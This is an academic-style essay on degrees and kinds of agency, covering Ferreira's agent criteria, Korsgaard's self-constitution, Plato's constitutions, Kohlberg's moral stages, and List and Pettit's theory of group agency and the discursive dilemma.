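Two of Ferreira's examples are chatbots. The first has no memory between conversations, though it may refuse a harmful request or ask what the user means. Ferreira says it doesn't weigh how much a situation matters, so it isn't an agent. The second has lasting memory and can use tools, and it considers what a tool would do before using it. This raises only one of its nine scores, from 0 to ½, and its average by less than six percentage points, but that is enough for it to count as an agent.

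Ferreira draws the line there on the grounds that agency consists in how the parts work together. A bicycle without a chain won't get anyone to work, however good its brakes are. This is a good reason to require goals and perception, since a system without them has nothing to act on. It is a weaker reason to require a way of weighing how much a situation matters, because a sponge larva seems to manage without anything so elaborate, and Chai and Railton count it as an agent. There is also no evidence yet that two people would give the same chatbot the same scores. Ferreira lists the reliability of scoring as an open problem and recommends marking the cases where one doubtful score decides the result.

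Ferreira also uses the word "autonomous" differently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. For them, a Waymo car is highly autonomous because it drives without help. For him, an agent is autonomous only if nobody keeps the authority to direct it on their own behalf. A self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore not autonomous, however well it drives.

### Levels of consciousness

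Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen make a similar argument about consciousness in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). They argue that deep anaesthesia, sleep, the states that can follow a coma and ordinary wakefulness differ in several ways, although doctors and scientists often talk as if they were steps on one scale. The differences include what a person can be conscious of and how far the person can use it in thinking, speaking and acting. Someone in a vivid dream may have rich experiences but be unable to answer a question, while a heavily sedated patient may experience very little and still squeeze a nurse's hand when asked. Neither is clearly "more conscious", just as neither A nor B is more of an agent.

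The parallel isn't exact, because Bayne and his colleagues also argue that being conscious doesn't come in degrees. On their view, a creature either has experiences or doesn't, and only the ways of being conscious vary. Dung and Chai and Railton think that agency does come in degrees, though of several sorts. Ferreira is closer to Bayne, since he separates whether something is an agent from how developed its agency is.

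Andrew Lee replies in *Degrees of Consciousness* that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees. His reply doesn't show that there is a single scale, because a property can come in degrees even when many pairs of cases can't be ranked. Dung notes that his account of agency has the same rationale as multidimensional accounts of animal consciousness, though he defines agency so that a system could in principle have a lot of it without any conscious experience.

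### How people rate other minds

Psychologists have studied whether people ordinarily use more than one scale when they think about minds. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had about 2,000 people compare thirteen characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, an adult man and woman, a dog, a chimpanzee, a robot, a dead woman and God. People rated which character in each pair was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. The survey covered eighteen such capacities.

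The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for many ratings, and found two. *Experience* included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while *agency* included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Adults scored high on both. The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, God scored the other way round, and the robot had some agency but almost no experience. People were more willing to punish characters with more agency, and more anxious to avoid harming characters with more experience.

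Even so, a single scale would capture most of the variation in the ratings, since experience accounted for 88% of it and agency for only 8%. The agency dimension matters mainly for unusual cases such as God and the baby.

Later researchers found different numbers of dimensions. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) asked people about forty capacities of a single entity, such as a beetle or a robot, and looked at which capacities individual people attributed together. They found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Bertram Malle (2019) found three different dimensions, which he could divide further into five. Kallie Tzelios and colleagues (2022) had each participant rate a wide range of entities and concluded that a single dimension described the ratings best.

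These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of dimensions depends on what the researchers asked about. Including God in a survey makes it easier to separate thought from feeling, and asking more questions about emotions makes it easier to divide feeling into kinds. All the studies also measure what people believe about minds, so finding that people think a robot can plan but not suffer isn't evidence that it can plan. But the dimensions people find when they describe real agents will also depend on which systems and abilities they include.

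### Correlated dimensions and a single score

Defenders of a single scale can accept that agency has several dimensions but argue that these are correlated. Vocabulary tests and number puzzles measure different abilities, but people who do well on one also tend to do well on the other. Psychologists summarise such correlations with a general factor of intelligence, and some researchers have reported a similar factor in how well groups perform. If agents that plan well also tend to learn well and act independently, we could learn a good deal about all three from one score.

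One reason to expect such correlations is that Chai and Railton's seven capacities depend on one another. Chai and Railton call them a connected "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal through changing circumstances. Another reason is that a single change can raise several scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that better reasoning may increase both autonomy and goal complexity, and in their table, a system with higher efficacy never has lower goal complexity. Dung argues that most of his dimensions are conceptually independent, but they could still be correlated.

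Generality doesn't fit the pattern as well, since Waymo has the highest efficacy of the four systems but less generality than either language model. Four systems are far too few to establish a correlation, and the people who scored them also chose them. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which discusses eight dimensions, points out that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make an agent's goals more coherent. For example, a language model might become better at every task and still pursue conflicting aims in different conversations.

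A correlation also holds only for a particular group. Among mammals, good planners may be good learners because the same brain tissue supports both abilities. But engineers can build a machine with only one of these abilities, so a score that works well for mammals could be misleading for machines.

Factor analysis would provide weights for ranking A and B, but they would be the weights that best capture the differences within the sample. If the sample contained mostly robots that differed in how much they could move and lift, efficacy would probably get a large weight and B would rank higher. If it contained mostly software that differed in the range of tasks it could do, generality would get more weight and A would rank higher. Adding other agents to the sample could therefore change the order of A and B, even if neither had changed. C would stay below both as long as all the weights were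 positive.

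## Whether more agency makes a better agent

A higher score for planning or efficacy doesn't make an agent better in every sense. Suppose a burglar learns to pick modern locks. He is now *more capable*, because he can achieve goals he couldn't before. If he also stops dropping plans halfway through, he is arguably *better as an agent*, meaning that he comes closer to what something has to be to act at all. Neither change makes him *morally better*, and both are worse for the people he robs.

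Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, illustrates the same contrast with houses. A mansion that blocks everyone's view of the lake is bad for the neighbourhood but isn't a bad house, whereas a house with a leaking roof is a bad house even if nobody minds. She argues that actions differ from houses because an action that is good as an action is also morally good.

### Korsgaard on action and unity

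Korsgaard starts from the difference between what people do, such as apologizing, and what merely happens in them, such as blushing. She objects that many philosophers leave out the person when they describe the mind as a fight between reason and passion in which the stronger force moves the body. If an apology is only what happens when shame outweighs pride, it is hard to see how it differs from a blush. She concludes that an action has to come from the person as a whole, not from some force inside the person.

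An agent therefore needs a way of turning many desires into one decision, much as a country does. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011), a critical notice of the book, gives the example of a Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology. The pundit speaks only for himself, but if the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada has made it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. Korsgaard thinks people have constitutions too, in which desire makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and willpower carries out the decision. Each time someone deliberates and acts, she brings these parts into order and makes herself a single agent. Korsgaard calls this *self-constitution*.

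The ordering follows two principles from Kant. The *hypothetical imperative* requires us to take the means to our ends, and without it a person wouldn't be the cause of anything. The *categorical imperative* requires us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. Korsgaard argues that without it the cause wouldn't be the person herself. She asks us to imagine someone who acts on a desire just this once, with no implication for any other case, even an identical one. Nothing would then distinguish this person from whatever she wanted at the moment, and if she acted this way all day, she would be only a heap of unrelated impulses.

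If the argument works, asking why an agent should follow these principles is like asking why a house should keep the rain out. A builder who pays no attention to rain is making something other than a house, rather than building houses by different rules. People still build leaky houses, and Korsgaard says that they also perform defective actions, since acting badly is the same activity as acting well, done worse. She writes that turning oneself into a unified agent "admits of degrees" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, 2017, *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*).

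Garnett finds a gap in the argument about the heap of impulses. On that argument, someone either acts on a general principle or isn't an agent at all, so it doesn't explain how one person could follow the categorical imperative more fully than another. Korsgaard bases degrees of agency on the claim that some principles unify a person better than others, which needs its own argument.

Garnett also doubts that agents need general principles. He borrows a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother decides that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, and she has no view about what other mothers should do. She just wants to act on her desire to keep this child. Few people would deny that she acts when she keeps the child. Korsgaard could reply that the mother treats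 her love as a reason and would do so again in the same situation, but Frankfurt doesn't describe her that way.

### Plato's five constitutions

Korsgaard takes her idea of a personal constitution from Plato. *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (Korsgaard, 2022), the Spanish translation of a 1999 essay, discusses an argument from Book I of the *Republic*. Socrates asks whether a band of thieves could carry out an unjust plan if they treated one another unjustly, and his opponent Thrasymachus agrees that they couldn't. Socrates then claims that injustice does to one person what it does to a band, so a completely unjust person could achieve nothing. But, as Korsgaard admits, unjust people seem to get a great deal done.

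Plato's fuller account comes in Books VIII and IX, where he describes five constitutions that a city or a soul can have:

| Constitution | Who rules the city | What rules the person | When unity fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristocracy | The wise, for everyone's good | Reason, for the good of the whole person | Never, according to Plato |
| Timocracy | Soldiers who love honour | Honour | When the right course looks shameful |
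| Oligarchy | The rich | Money and long-term gain | When temptation overcomes self-repression |
| Democracy | Everyone equally | Whichever desire comes up next | When one desire undoes another |
| Tyranny | One man | A single obsession | See below |

A timocratic commander may be unable to surrender even when surrender would save his city. An oligarchic person holds back expensive desires because satisfying them is unprofitable, not because she thinks it would be bad, so the desires stay strong and she may act on them when she gets the chance.

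Korsgaard illustrates the democratic person with a student called Jeremy. He sits down to study, feels restless and goes for a walk. On the way he sees a book in a shop window, but before he can look at it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. Another student's desires might happen to fit together, but only by luck, because neither student has any way of making their desires fit.

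Plato's five constitutions bear on whether agents differ in degree or in kind, because they are distinct categories that also form a ranking. They apply to both groups and individuals. A single city can pass from each constitution to the next, so for cities they are stages. They are mostly types when applied to individuals, because Plato usually describes people as changing between generations. For example, the timocratic man's son sees his father ruined and turns to making money.

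But unity alone can't explain the ranking. A man with one obsession may be far more unified than Jeremy, yet Plato puts tyranny below democracy. Korsgaard notices this and says that the tyrant's unity isn't fragile in the way that the three middle constitutions are. In what she calls only a sketch, she compares him to someone who arranges his whole life around a delusion and loses his grip on the world. That may well be a reason to think the tyrant worse off than Jeremy, but it doesn't concern his unity.

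### The well-organised criminal

A less dramatic but harder case for the theory would be a woman who has run a smuggling ring for thirty years. She plans carefully, never drinks, keeps her word to her partners and would go to prison before betraying them. She also orders the killing of anyone who threatens the business. She seems more unified than most honest people, many of whom live a little like Jeremy.

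Korsgaard can reply that the smuggler's unity depends on her circumstances. Perhaps loyalty and profit have never conflicted for her, and if they did she would no longer be unified. The obvious response is that a potential conflict does no harm if it never arises. Korsgaard answers that a commitment to justice must be unconditional, since someone who decides to be just unless it becomes too painful hasn't decided to be just. A just person may still give up a secret under torture, but she will have failed at what she set out to do. However, the smuggler can commit herself to the ring in the same unconditional way, and she might hold out under torture too. Korsgaard mentions a similar objection about a consistent egoist who pursues her own interests throughout her life. She answers that nobody can state a coherent principle of egoism, and leaves the argument for this to another paper.

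Pauer-Studer points out that serious wrongdoing often involves careful reflection and planning. She also finds an inconsistency in Korsgaard's account. Korsgaard's argument for morality says that anyone who governs herself is already following the categorical imperative, but her explanation of bad action says that bad people govern themselves by some other law, such as honour or obsession. If self-government requires the categorical imperative, nobody can govern themselves by another law, but if people can, then self-government doesn't lead to morality. In *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, Rose-Barry (2017) also argues that Korsgaard can't adequately account for evil.

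Plato's band of thieves suggests where the argument goes wrong. The thieves have to be fair to one another to cooperate, but they don't have to be fair to their victims. In the same way, a person whose desires, reason and willpower each do their own job has order within herself, but that doesn't determine how she treats anyone else. Korsgaard herself says that a legislature can pass an unjust law by the correct procedure, and such a law is still the state's own act.

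Korsgaard knows that her argument needs a further step to cover how we treat other people. She argues that reasons are public, so whatever counts as a reason for one rational being must have force for all. Pauer-Studer replies that the smuggler could tell everyone she killed a rival to protect her profits, and they would all understand her reason without having any reason to help her.

Pauer-Studer prefers to treat the categorical imperative as a rule of morality, not of agency in general. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but one who rejects the rules altogether has stopped playing. Similarly, someone who tells a lie is still a moral agent, while someone who refuses to recognise any claims by other people puts that status at risk, though they remain an agent. This seems the best description of the smuggler. Acting at all requires some unity, and more of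 it may make someone a better agent, but it can serve bad ends as well as good ones.

### Declining to be an agent

Even if Korsgaard were right about what agency requires, someone could ask why it matters. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a person who accepts that she can't count as an agent unless she aims to constitute herself, but says she is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is just like an agent except that it lacks this aim. Knowing what makes something an agent shouldn't give anyone a reason to be one, just as knowing which rules make a game chess doesn't give anyone a reason to play it.

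The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. Korsgaard says that even choosing not to act is a kind of action, so a would-be shmagent who decides to give up agency exercises it in deciding. But someone can be unable to leave a game and still have no reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day might move his pieces without caring whether he wins.

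Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, gives a better reply. She argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man who had no good reason to become a father can still have good reason to feed his daughter. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also thinks that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, and that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standard comes from.

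The father's case shows that we can have reasons within a role without having a reason to take it up. It doesn't show that agency is a role of this kind, because his reason to feed his daughter comes from her hunger and not from the definition of a father. Enoch's question therefore still needs an answer. The smuggler is a bigger problem for Korsgaard, because the smuggler can accept that she ought to be a good agent and still go on smuggling.

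### Millgram's case against one ideal

Korsgaard judges real agents by how close they come to one ideal. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, argues that there is no such ideal. He takes the central feature of agency to be *determination*, the tendency to stay on course despite interference. If someone kicks a ball across a car park towards her car, a gust of wind may blow it off course. If she walks to the car herself, she allows for the wind, steps round the children playing there and arrives anyway. Agents also have to withstand good reasons for giving up. Millgram has a friend who keeps one day a week free for gardening and running, though something, such as an injured colleague or a broken hard drive, always seems to justify working.

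What keeps an agent on course depends on where it is. An official who won't accept favours does well in an honest organisation, but gets nothing done in one where every decision depends on trading them. Good health usually helps people carry out their plans, but in wartime the army conscripts the healthy while the sick carry on with their lives. Millgram applies the same point to whole ways of being organised as an agent:

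- An agent that runs on *goals* is lost when they no longer make sense. A courtier who only wants to rise among the nobility has nothing to do after a revolution abolishes it.
- An agent that runs on *plans* does well in a stable society. Someone so poor that every small expense upsets her arrangements gains little from planning.
- An agent that runs on *feedback* does more of whatever feels good. It can find new goals when the old ones fail, but it is open to addiction.

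Millgram doubts that we can make sense of an ideal agent that could switch between these without limit as its circumstances changed. He agrees that people switch to some extent, as when a researcher becomes a dean and starts to make decisions in a different way. His example of switching without limit is Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, about a man who fits in wherever he goes. Zelig would fit into a hostile society because he was afraid, but in a newly founded kibbutz he would have to fit in because he shared its ideals. If his reasons for caring about fitting in change completely, it isn't clear that he is still pursuing the same aim. Determination means sticking to an aim, so it isn't clear what determination would be for an agent that could change in every respect.

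This weakens Korsgaard's ranking more than her account of action. She could reply that she never promised success, and that a just person who fails at everything is still the author of what she does. But she also claims that while other constitutions hold together only in some circumstances, a perfectly just soul would hold together in all of them, and Millgram gives us reason to doubt that any constitution could.

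Millgram's argument still allows some comparisons, such as how well two planners in the same town keep to their plans. It is harder to compare a planner with someone who relies on feedback when each would do better than the other under different conditions of luck or money. Some pairs of agents have no overall ranking, as can happen when things are scored on several dimensions.

### Kohlberg's stages of moral judgment

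Even if better agency doesn't guarantee better morals, the two might grow together over a lifetime. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave the best-known account of moral growth. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, traces it to interviews with children and adolescents for his 1958 dissertation. Tomasello's stages of agency are complete by about age four, whereas Kohlberg's moral stages continue into adulthood.

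Kohlberg told people short stories and asked them what the main character should do. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. A chemist has a drug that might save her but charges ten times what it costs to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. Should he steal it? Kohlberg was interested in people's reasons more than in whether they said yes or no, and he sorted the reasons into six stages:

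1. *Punishment*: Heinz shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison.
2. *Exchange*: he should steal if he wants his wife to live and look after him.
3. *Good relationships*: he should steal, because a good husband would.
4. *Social order*: he shouldn't, because society would collapse if everyone broke the law.
5. *Rights and agreements*: he should, because laws exist to protect people's rights and this one is failing to protect a life.
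6. *Universal principles*: he should, because anyone would agree to it without knowing whether they were Heinz, his wife or the chemist.

The first two stages make up the *preconventional* level. Simply Psychology's *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* gives the example of a child at this level who thinks she behaved well because she got a sweet for it. Stages 3 and 4 are *conventional*, and stages 5 and 6 are *postconventional*.

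Kohlberg claimed that the later stages are more adequate because each stage lets people settle conflicts that they couldn't settle at the one before. To say when a law is unjust, for example, someone has to think beyond social order and ask what laws are for. He also thought that a good moral judgment should be reversible, so that we could still accept it after changing places with anyone involved. The chemist's claim that he has a right to the price fails this test, because he wouldn't defend it if he were the one dying of cancer.

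These standards are reasonable, but they are philosophical, and evidence about children could not establish them. James Rest, a psychologist who worked in Kohlberg's tradition, found that people tend to prefer the most advanced reasoning they can understand. This suggests that the later stages seem better to those who have reached them. But a utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most happiness, might agree that stage 5 improves on stage 2 and still deny that reversibility is the final test.

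Kohlberg's stages also rank how people justify their choices, not how well they behave, so the smuggler could probably explain very well why laws exist and still break them. In a 1980 review, Augusto Blasi found that most studies showed some connection between higher-stage reasoning and moral behaviour, but its strength varied a good deal.

### Twenty years of interviews

The best evidence that the stages come in a fixed order is a study by Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1983). They interviewed 58 boys from working-class and middle-class families in the Chicago area every three or four years for two decades. The boys were 10, 13 or 16 when the study began.

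No participant skipped a stage. Participants moved backwards between consecutive interviews in only about 4% of cases, few enough to be scoring errors. Those with more education tended to reach higher stages. Hardly anyone got beyond stage 4 before adulthood, only a minority ever reached stage 5, and nobody scored at stage 6, so only Kohlberg's philosophical argument supports ranking it highest.

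The researchers had revised the scoring system during the study. In 1969, Kohlberg and Richard Kramer had reported that some of these participants seemed to fall back to stage 2 as students. Kohlberg later decided that the students had begun to question conventional morality and only sounded like younger children. Under the new definitions, most of the backward steps disappeared. This may have been a better reading of what the students said, but it means the fixed order depends partly on how the researchers defined the stages.

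Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that he had built a theory of human development from interviews with boys. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she contrasts two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake says that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy wonders whether Heinz could borrow the money or reason with the chemist, and worries about what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. Amy gets a lower score, but Gilligan argues that she is considering a different question, which is how to look after people without breaking the relationships between them.

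Later research gives little support to the idea that Kohlberg's method scores women lower than men. Lawrence Walker's reviews found that most studies showed no difference. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde (2000) combined 113 studies and found that women appealed to care slightly more than men did, and men appealed to justice slightly more than women did. The rest of Gilligan's objection doesn't depend on sex. If care and justice are separate abilities, someone can be advanced in one but not the other, and a single sequence of stages won't show this.

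People also don't seem to occupy one stage at a time. In Colby's study, about 70% of a participant's judgments typically fell in his main stage and nearly all the rest in a neighbouring one. That fits the theory fairly well, since someone moving from one stage to the next should use both for a while. Other methods give less orderly results. Rest's Defining Issues Test asks people which considerations on a list matter most, so they don't have to come up with their own. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein used it with 234 people in three age groups to repeat an earlier study of how the stages are ordered. They failed to replicate its results and found no clear evidence of a specific order. But recognising a good reason is easier than thinking of one, so the two methods may not measure the same thing.

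The situation also affects which reasons people give. Kathy Denton and Dennis Krebs (1990) found that people gave less advanced reasons at bars and parties than at a university, and less advanced reasons about drink-driving than about Kohlberg's stories. If someone thinks about Heinz in terms of rights and about her own drive home in terms of getting caught, it makes little sense to ask which stage she is really at. The kinds of reason are distinct, but she may gradually rely more on some and less on others as she grows up.

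## How groups become agents

Groups of people have to become agents, and many never do, whereas a child is already an agent well before anyone asks whether she is becoming a better one.

Suppose the only shop in a village is about to close, and forty people gather outside to complain. "The village is furious" then means only that most of these people are furious, and a list of what each of them thinks and does would describe the group completely. That night a pipe bursts in the shop, and a dozen neighbours form a line to move the stock to safety. They are acting jointly, like the rescuers on Pettit's beach, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would do about the shop's lease.

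A week later the villagers elect a committee of three, which meets every month, votes and keeps minutes. It can deal with questions that nobody had thought of when it was elected. Five years later the shop belongs to a company with a manager, paid staff and contracts with suppliers, and none of the original committee members is still involved.

In *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action*, Baker and Ebling contrast joint activity with group agency. People who dance or cook dinner together take part because they have similar attitudes to what they are doing, whereas a university's attitudes may be entirely different from those of its members. Baker and Ebling think the two probably lie on a spectrum with fuzzy boundaries, but suspect that no single theory could cover both. Joint activity and group agency could therefore differ in kind even if one can gradually become the other.

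### A committee that contradicts itself

The committee agrees to buy the shop if it would pay its way (p) and the building is sound (q), and not otherwise. Its members vote as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Most members think the shop would cover its costs, and most think the building is sound, but most also deny that both are true. The committee's majority views are inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. This happens because Asha and Ben form the majority on the shop's costs, while Asha and Carol form the majority on the building, so only Asha accepts both claims.

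Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If the judges disagree in the same pattern as the committee, a vote on liability clears the defendant, while separate votes on the contract and the breach make the defendant liable. The general problem, called the *discursive dilemma*, is that a group can't always follow its members' votes on every question and also have consistent views.

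The committee would still face the dilemma if it voted only on whether to buy, because later questions will be connected with earlier decisions. In List and Pettit's example, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. The tax cut, the defence spending and the protection of everything else could each have the support of a different majority. If the party also refuses to borrow, nobody could carry out its programme. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and has to respond by reasoning as a group.

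### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem, but List and Pettit proved that a wide range of rules can't. They set three conditions on any rule that turns members' judgments into the group's judgments:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
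- *Anonymity*: exchanging the judgments of any two members makes no difference to the result, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments about that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

They also require the group's judgments to be *complete* (it accepts each proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". No rule for such a group can satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and always produce judgments that meet all three requirements.

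The committee's votes prove this for three members. Exactly two members accept each of p, q and "not both". By anonymity and systematicity, propositions with equal support must get the same verdict, so the committee must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", the negation of "not both", but "p and q" entails p, which it has rejected.

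This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires unanimity. It works for larger groups too. In a group of five, two members might accept both p and q, one only p, one only q, and one neither. Each of the three propositions then has three supporters.

### How a group makes up its mind

No rule can meet all the requirements, so a group has to give up one. It can drop universal domain if its members' views are similar enough. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The majority will then agree with the person in the middle on every question, so its views will be consistent because that person's are. Asha, Ben and Carol can't form such a line. Carol alone rejects p, Ben alone rejects q and Asha alone accepts both, so each would have to stand at one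 of the line's two ends.

Dropping anonymity means letting someone, such as the chair, decide for everyone. Dropping completeness means leaving some questions open. With $k$ propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, a group stays consistent if it accepts only what more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members accept. The committee would need unanimity, so it would have no view about anything. With 100 propositions, a group would need majorities of more than 99%, and List and Pettit point out that such groups would seldom get anything done.

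The most practical option is to drop systematicity. The committee can vote on p and q, then accept whatever follows. It would then buy the shop, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks a different condition for buying it fails. One doubts that the danger is serious, another that the guard would work, and the third that they can afford it. If they vote on the conditions separately, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company buys the guard.

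The company's decision still depends entirely on how individuals voted, so there is no need to imagine a mind that exists apart from them. But someone who only asked each employee whether to give up the pay rise would predict the wrong outcome. She would also have to know how the company reaches decisions.

Voting on premises has two weaknesses. Members may disagree about which questions are the premises, and someone who dislikes the likely conclusion can vote against a premise he accepts. Pettit describes a more flexible procedure in which members check each new vote against the earlier ones. If there is a conflict, they find the smallest inconsistent set of votes and discuss which to give up. The committee could decide that the building isn't sound after all, or that the shop would lose money, or that both conditions hold and it should buy. The original votes don't determine which of these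 it will choose, so Pettit concludes that the group has to make up its own mind.

This check resembles the extra layer of control that Tomasello finds in great apes, because the committee now monitors its own decisions.

Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) raises a puzzle about how such a practice could start. A collection of people is supposed to become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but it seems that only an agent can undertake anything. One possible answer is that the villagers adopt the procedure as individuals acting jointly, as they did when they passed the boxes along the line. The practice could also develop gradually, in the way that mammals evolved without there being a first mammal. The chair might get into the habit of pointing out contradictions, and the others might come to expect it, without there being a first meeting at which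 the committee was an agent.

### Reliability and the threshold for group agency

Pettit says that if the members can't agree on which vote to give up, they fail "as a purported group" and may have to dissolve. This makes group agency sound all-or-nothing, but his robot is still an agent if it sometimes knocks a bottle over, and people who hold contradictory beliefs are still agents. A company with some contradictions should count as an agent too.

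How many it will have depends on its procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three members is equally likely to accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither, whatever the others think. Simple majority voting leads to a contradiction when one member accepts both, one only p and one only q. The probability of this is

$$\frac{3!}{4^3}=\frac{6}{64}\approx 9.4\%$$

The committee would therefore be consistent about nine times out of ten, but its chance of avoiding contradictions over ten unrelated pairs of questions would be only $(58/64)^{10}$, or about 37%. In a very large group of this kind, the chance of a contradiction on a single pair would be about 25%. Groups whose members tend to agree would do better. A committee that always checked its votes and settled every conflict would have no such contradictions, and one that usually checked them would have a few.

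Reliability is thus a matter of degree, but group agency requires more than reliability. A group that obeys a dictator may be perfectly consistent, but Pettit suggests it might be better to describe such a group as one person with many helpers. A group that accepts only what all its members believe can also be consistent, because it has hardly any views.

According to Baker and Ebling, List and Pettit treat group agency as a threshold concept, with many types of group agent along a spectrum. This seems right, although the threshold is vague. When a group starts checking its decisions against each other, it changes how it controls its behaviour, and voting more often would never produce that change. But a company may check its accounts every month and never compare the sales team's promises with what the warehouse can deliver. There is no exact proportion of its business that it must check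 before it counts as an agent.

### From committee to company

In a company, the positions matter more than the people who fill them. When a shop's manager leaves, the next one takes over the budget, the suppliers and any earlier promises. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, remarks that nothing fundamental changed for Apple when Steve Jobs died. He also argues that if a company had the same aims as its members, most of them could never go on strike against it. Strikes show that a company's aims differ from its workers' aims, but a sceptic could say that the company's aims are just those of its owners.

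Some animal groups also outlast their members. A bee colony works as a unit to find food and nesting sites, but Pettit thinks bees play their parts more or less mechanically. People have to go along with an organisation knowingly, though not always willingly. Someone who takes a job because she would otherwise starve still knows that she is helping the company operate.

Companies can also make commitments. Pettit starts from Thomas Hobbes's idea that a group can act through an authorised spokesperson. If the manager announces, with the right authority, that the shop will open on Sundays, her announcement gives the company that intention rather than reporting one it already had. Pettit contrasts this with someone who reports her own intention and then fails to act on it. She can excuse herself by saying that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A company can't claim to have misread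 its mind, because the announcement settled what it intended. When it makes a promise, it also gives up the excuse of having changed its mind.

In *Group Agents Are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit distinguishes personal from non-personal agents. A non-personal agent, such as a dog or a simple robot, acts on its goals and its picture of the world. A personal agent can also speak for itself, and others can hold it to what it says. By this standard, the bee colony is non-personal and the company is personal, at least in how it functions. Pettit treats moral status as a separate matter. Personal and non-personal agents differ in kind, because a colony could get much better at finding food without becoming any more able to make a promise.

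People who join a group agent can feel that they can do less than they could alone. Baker and Ebling describe Kira, a character based on several real people, who took a job in a university's diversity office because she cares about diversity. She spends her days on emails and meetings, and feels she has to get through a maze to reach anything that matters. People who cook together usually feel the opposite. Baker and Ebling suggest that Kira's experience differs because the university's goals are remote from her work and hard for her to change. They present her case as typical of badly organised groups, but it isn't evidence of how common the feeling is.

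### Rovane on unity by effort

List and Pettit assume that the people who make up a group agent remain complete agents themselves. Rovane (2014) denies this, arguing that having one body is not enough to make someone a single agent. On her view, an agent exists where there is rational unity, which involves resolving conflicts between beliefs, accepting what those beliefs imply and ranking preferences. This takes effort, and people can achieve it across a whole human life, within part of one, or together as a group.

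Suppose the shop's manager would gladly give food to a neighbour who can't pay, but at work she refuses because she is reasoning from the company's budget. On Rovane's view, that reasoning belongs to the company's point of view, and the manager's own point of view covers only part of her life. Group agency typically divides its members in this way.

Most people would say the manager is one agent with two roles. She may feel ashamed that evening and think about resigning, and the neighbour can blame her for refusing. Rovane could reply that the shame and the thought of resigning are the kind of effort her account describes, since the manager is trying to bring her whole life under one point of view. If the manager never tried, the two sets of reasons could continue side by side. This is a good account of how people become unified, but it is less convincing as a way of counting agents, because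 the neighbour doesn't have to find out how unified the manager is before blaming her.

Rovane also doubts that voting can give a group a point of view, even with safeguards against contradiction. Asha and Ben might both vote that the shop would cover its costs, Asha because she expects more tourists and Ben because he expects lower rents. If someone asks why the committee believes this, there may be no answer. A committee that discussed its reasons and agreed on them would be better able to explain its belief than one that only fixed its inconsistent votes.

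Her comparison with individuals does weaken the objection that a group agent's unity is artificial because it depends on rules and meetings. Korsgaard, following Plato's comparison between a city and a soul, also thinks people have to unify themselves. If they are right, the need to work at unity doesn't make groups a different kind of agent from people.

### Groups that keep themselves going

Lewis-Martin thinks that Rovane, like List and Pettit, models agency too closely on the human mind. He applies the definition of minimal agency to groups instead, so a group can be an agent only if its processes sustain one another and each would run down without the others.

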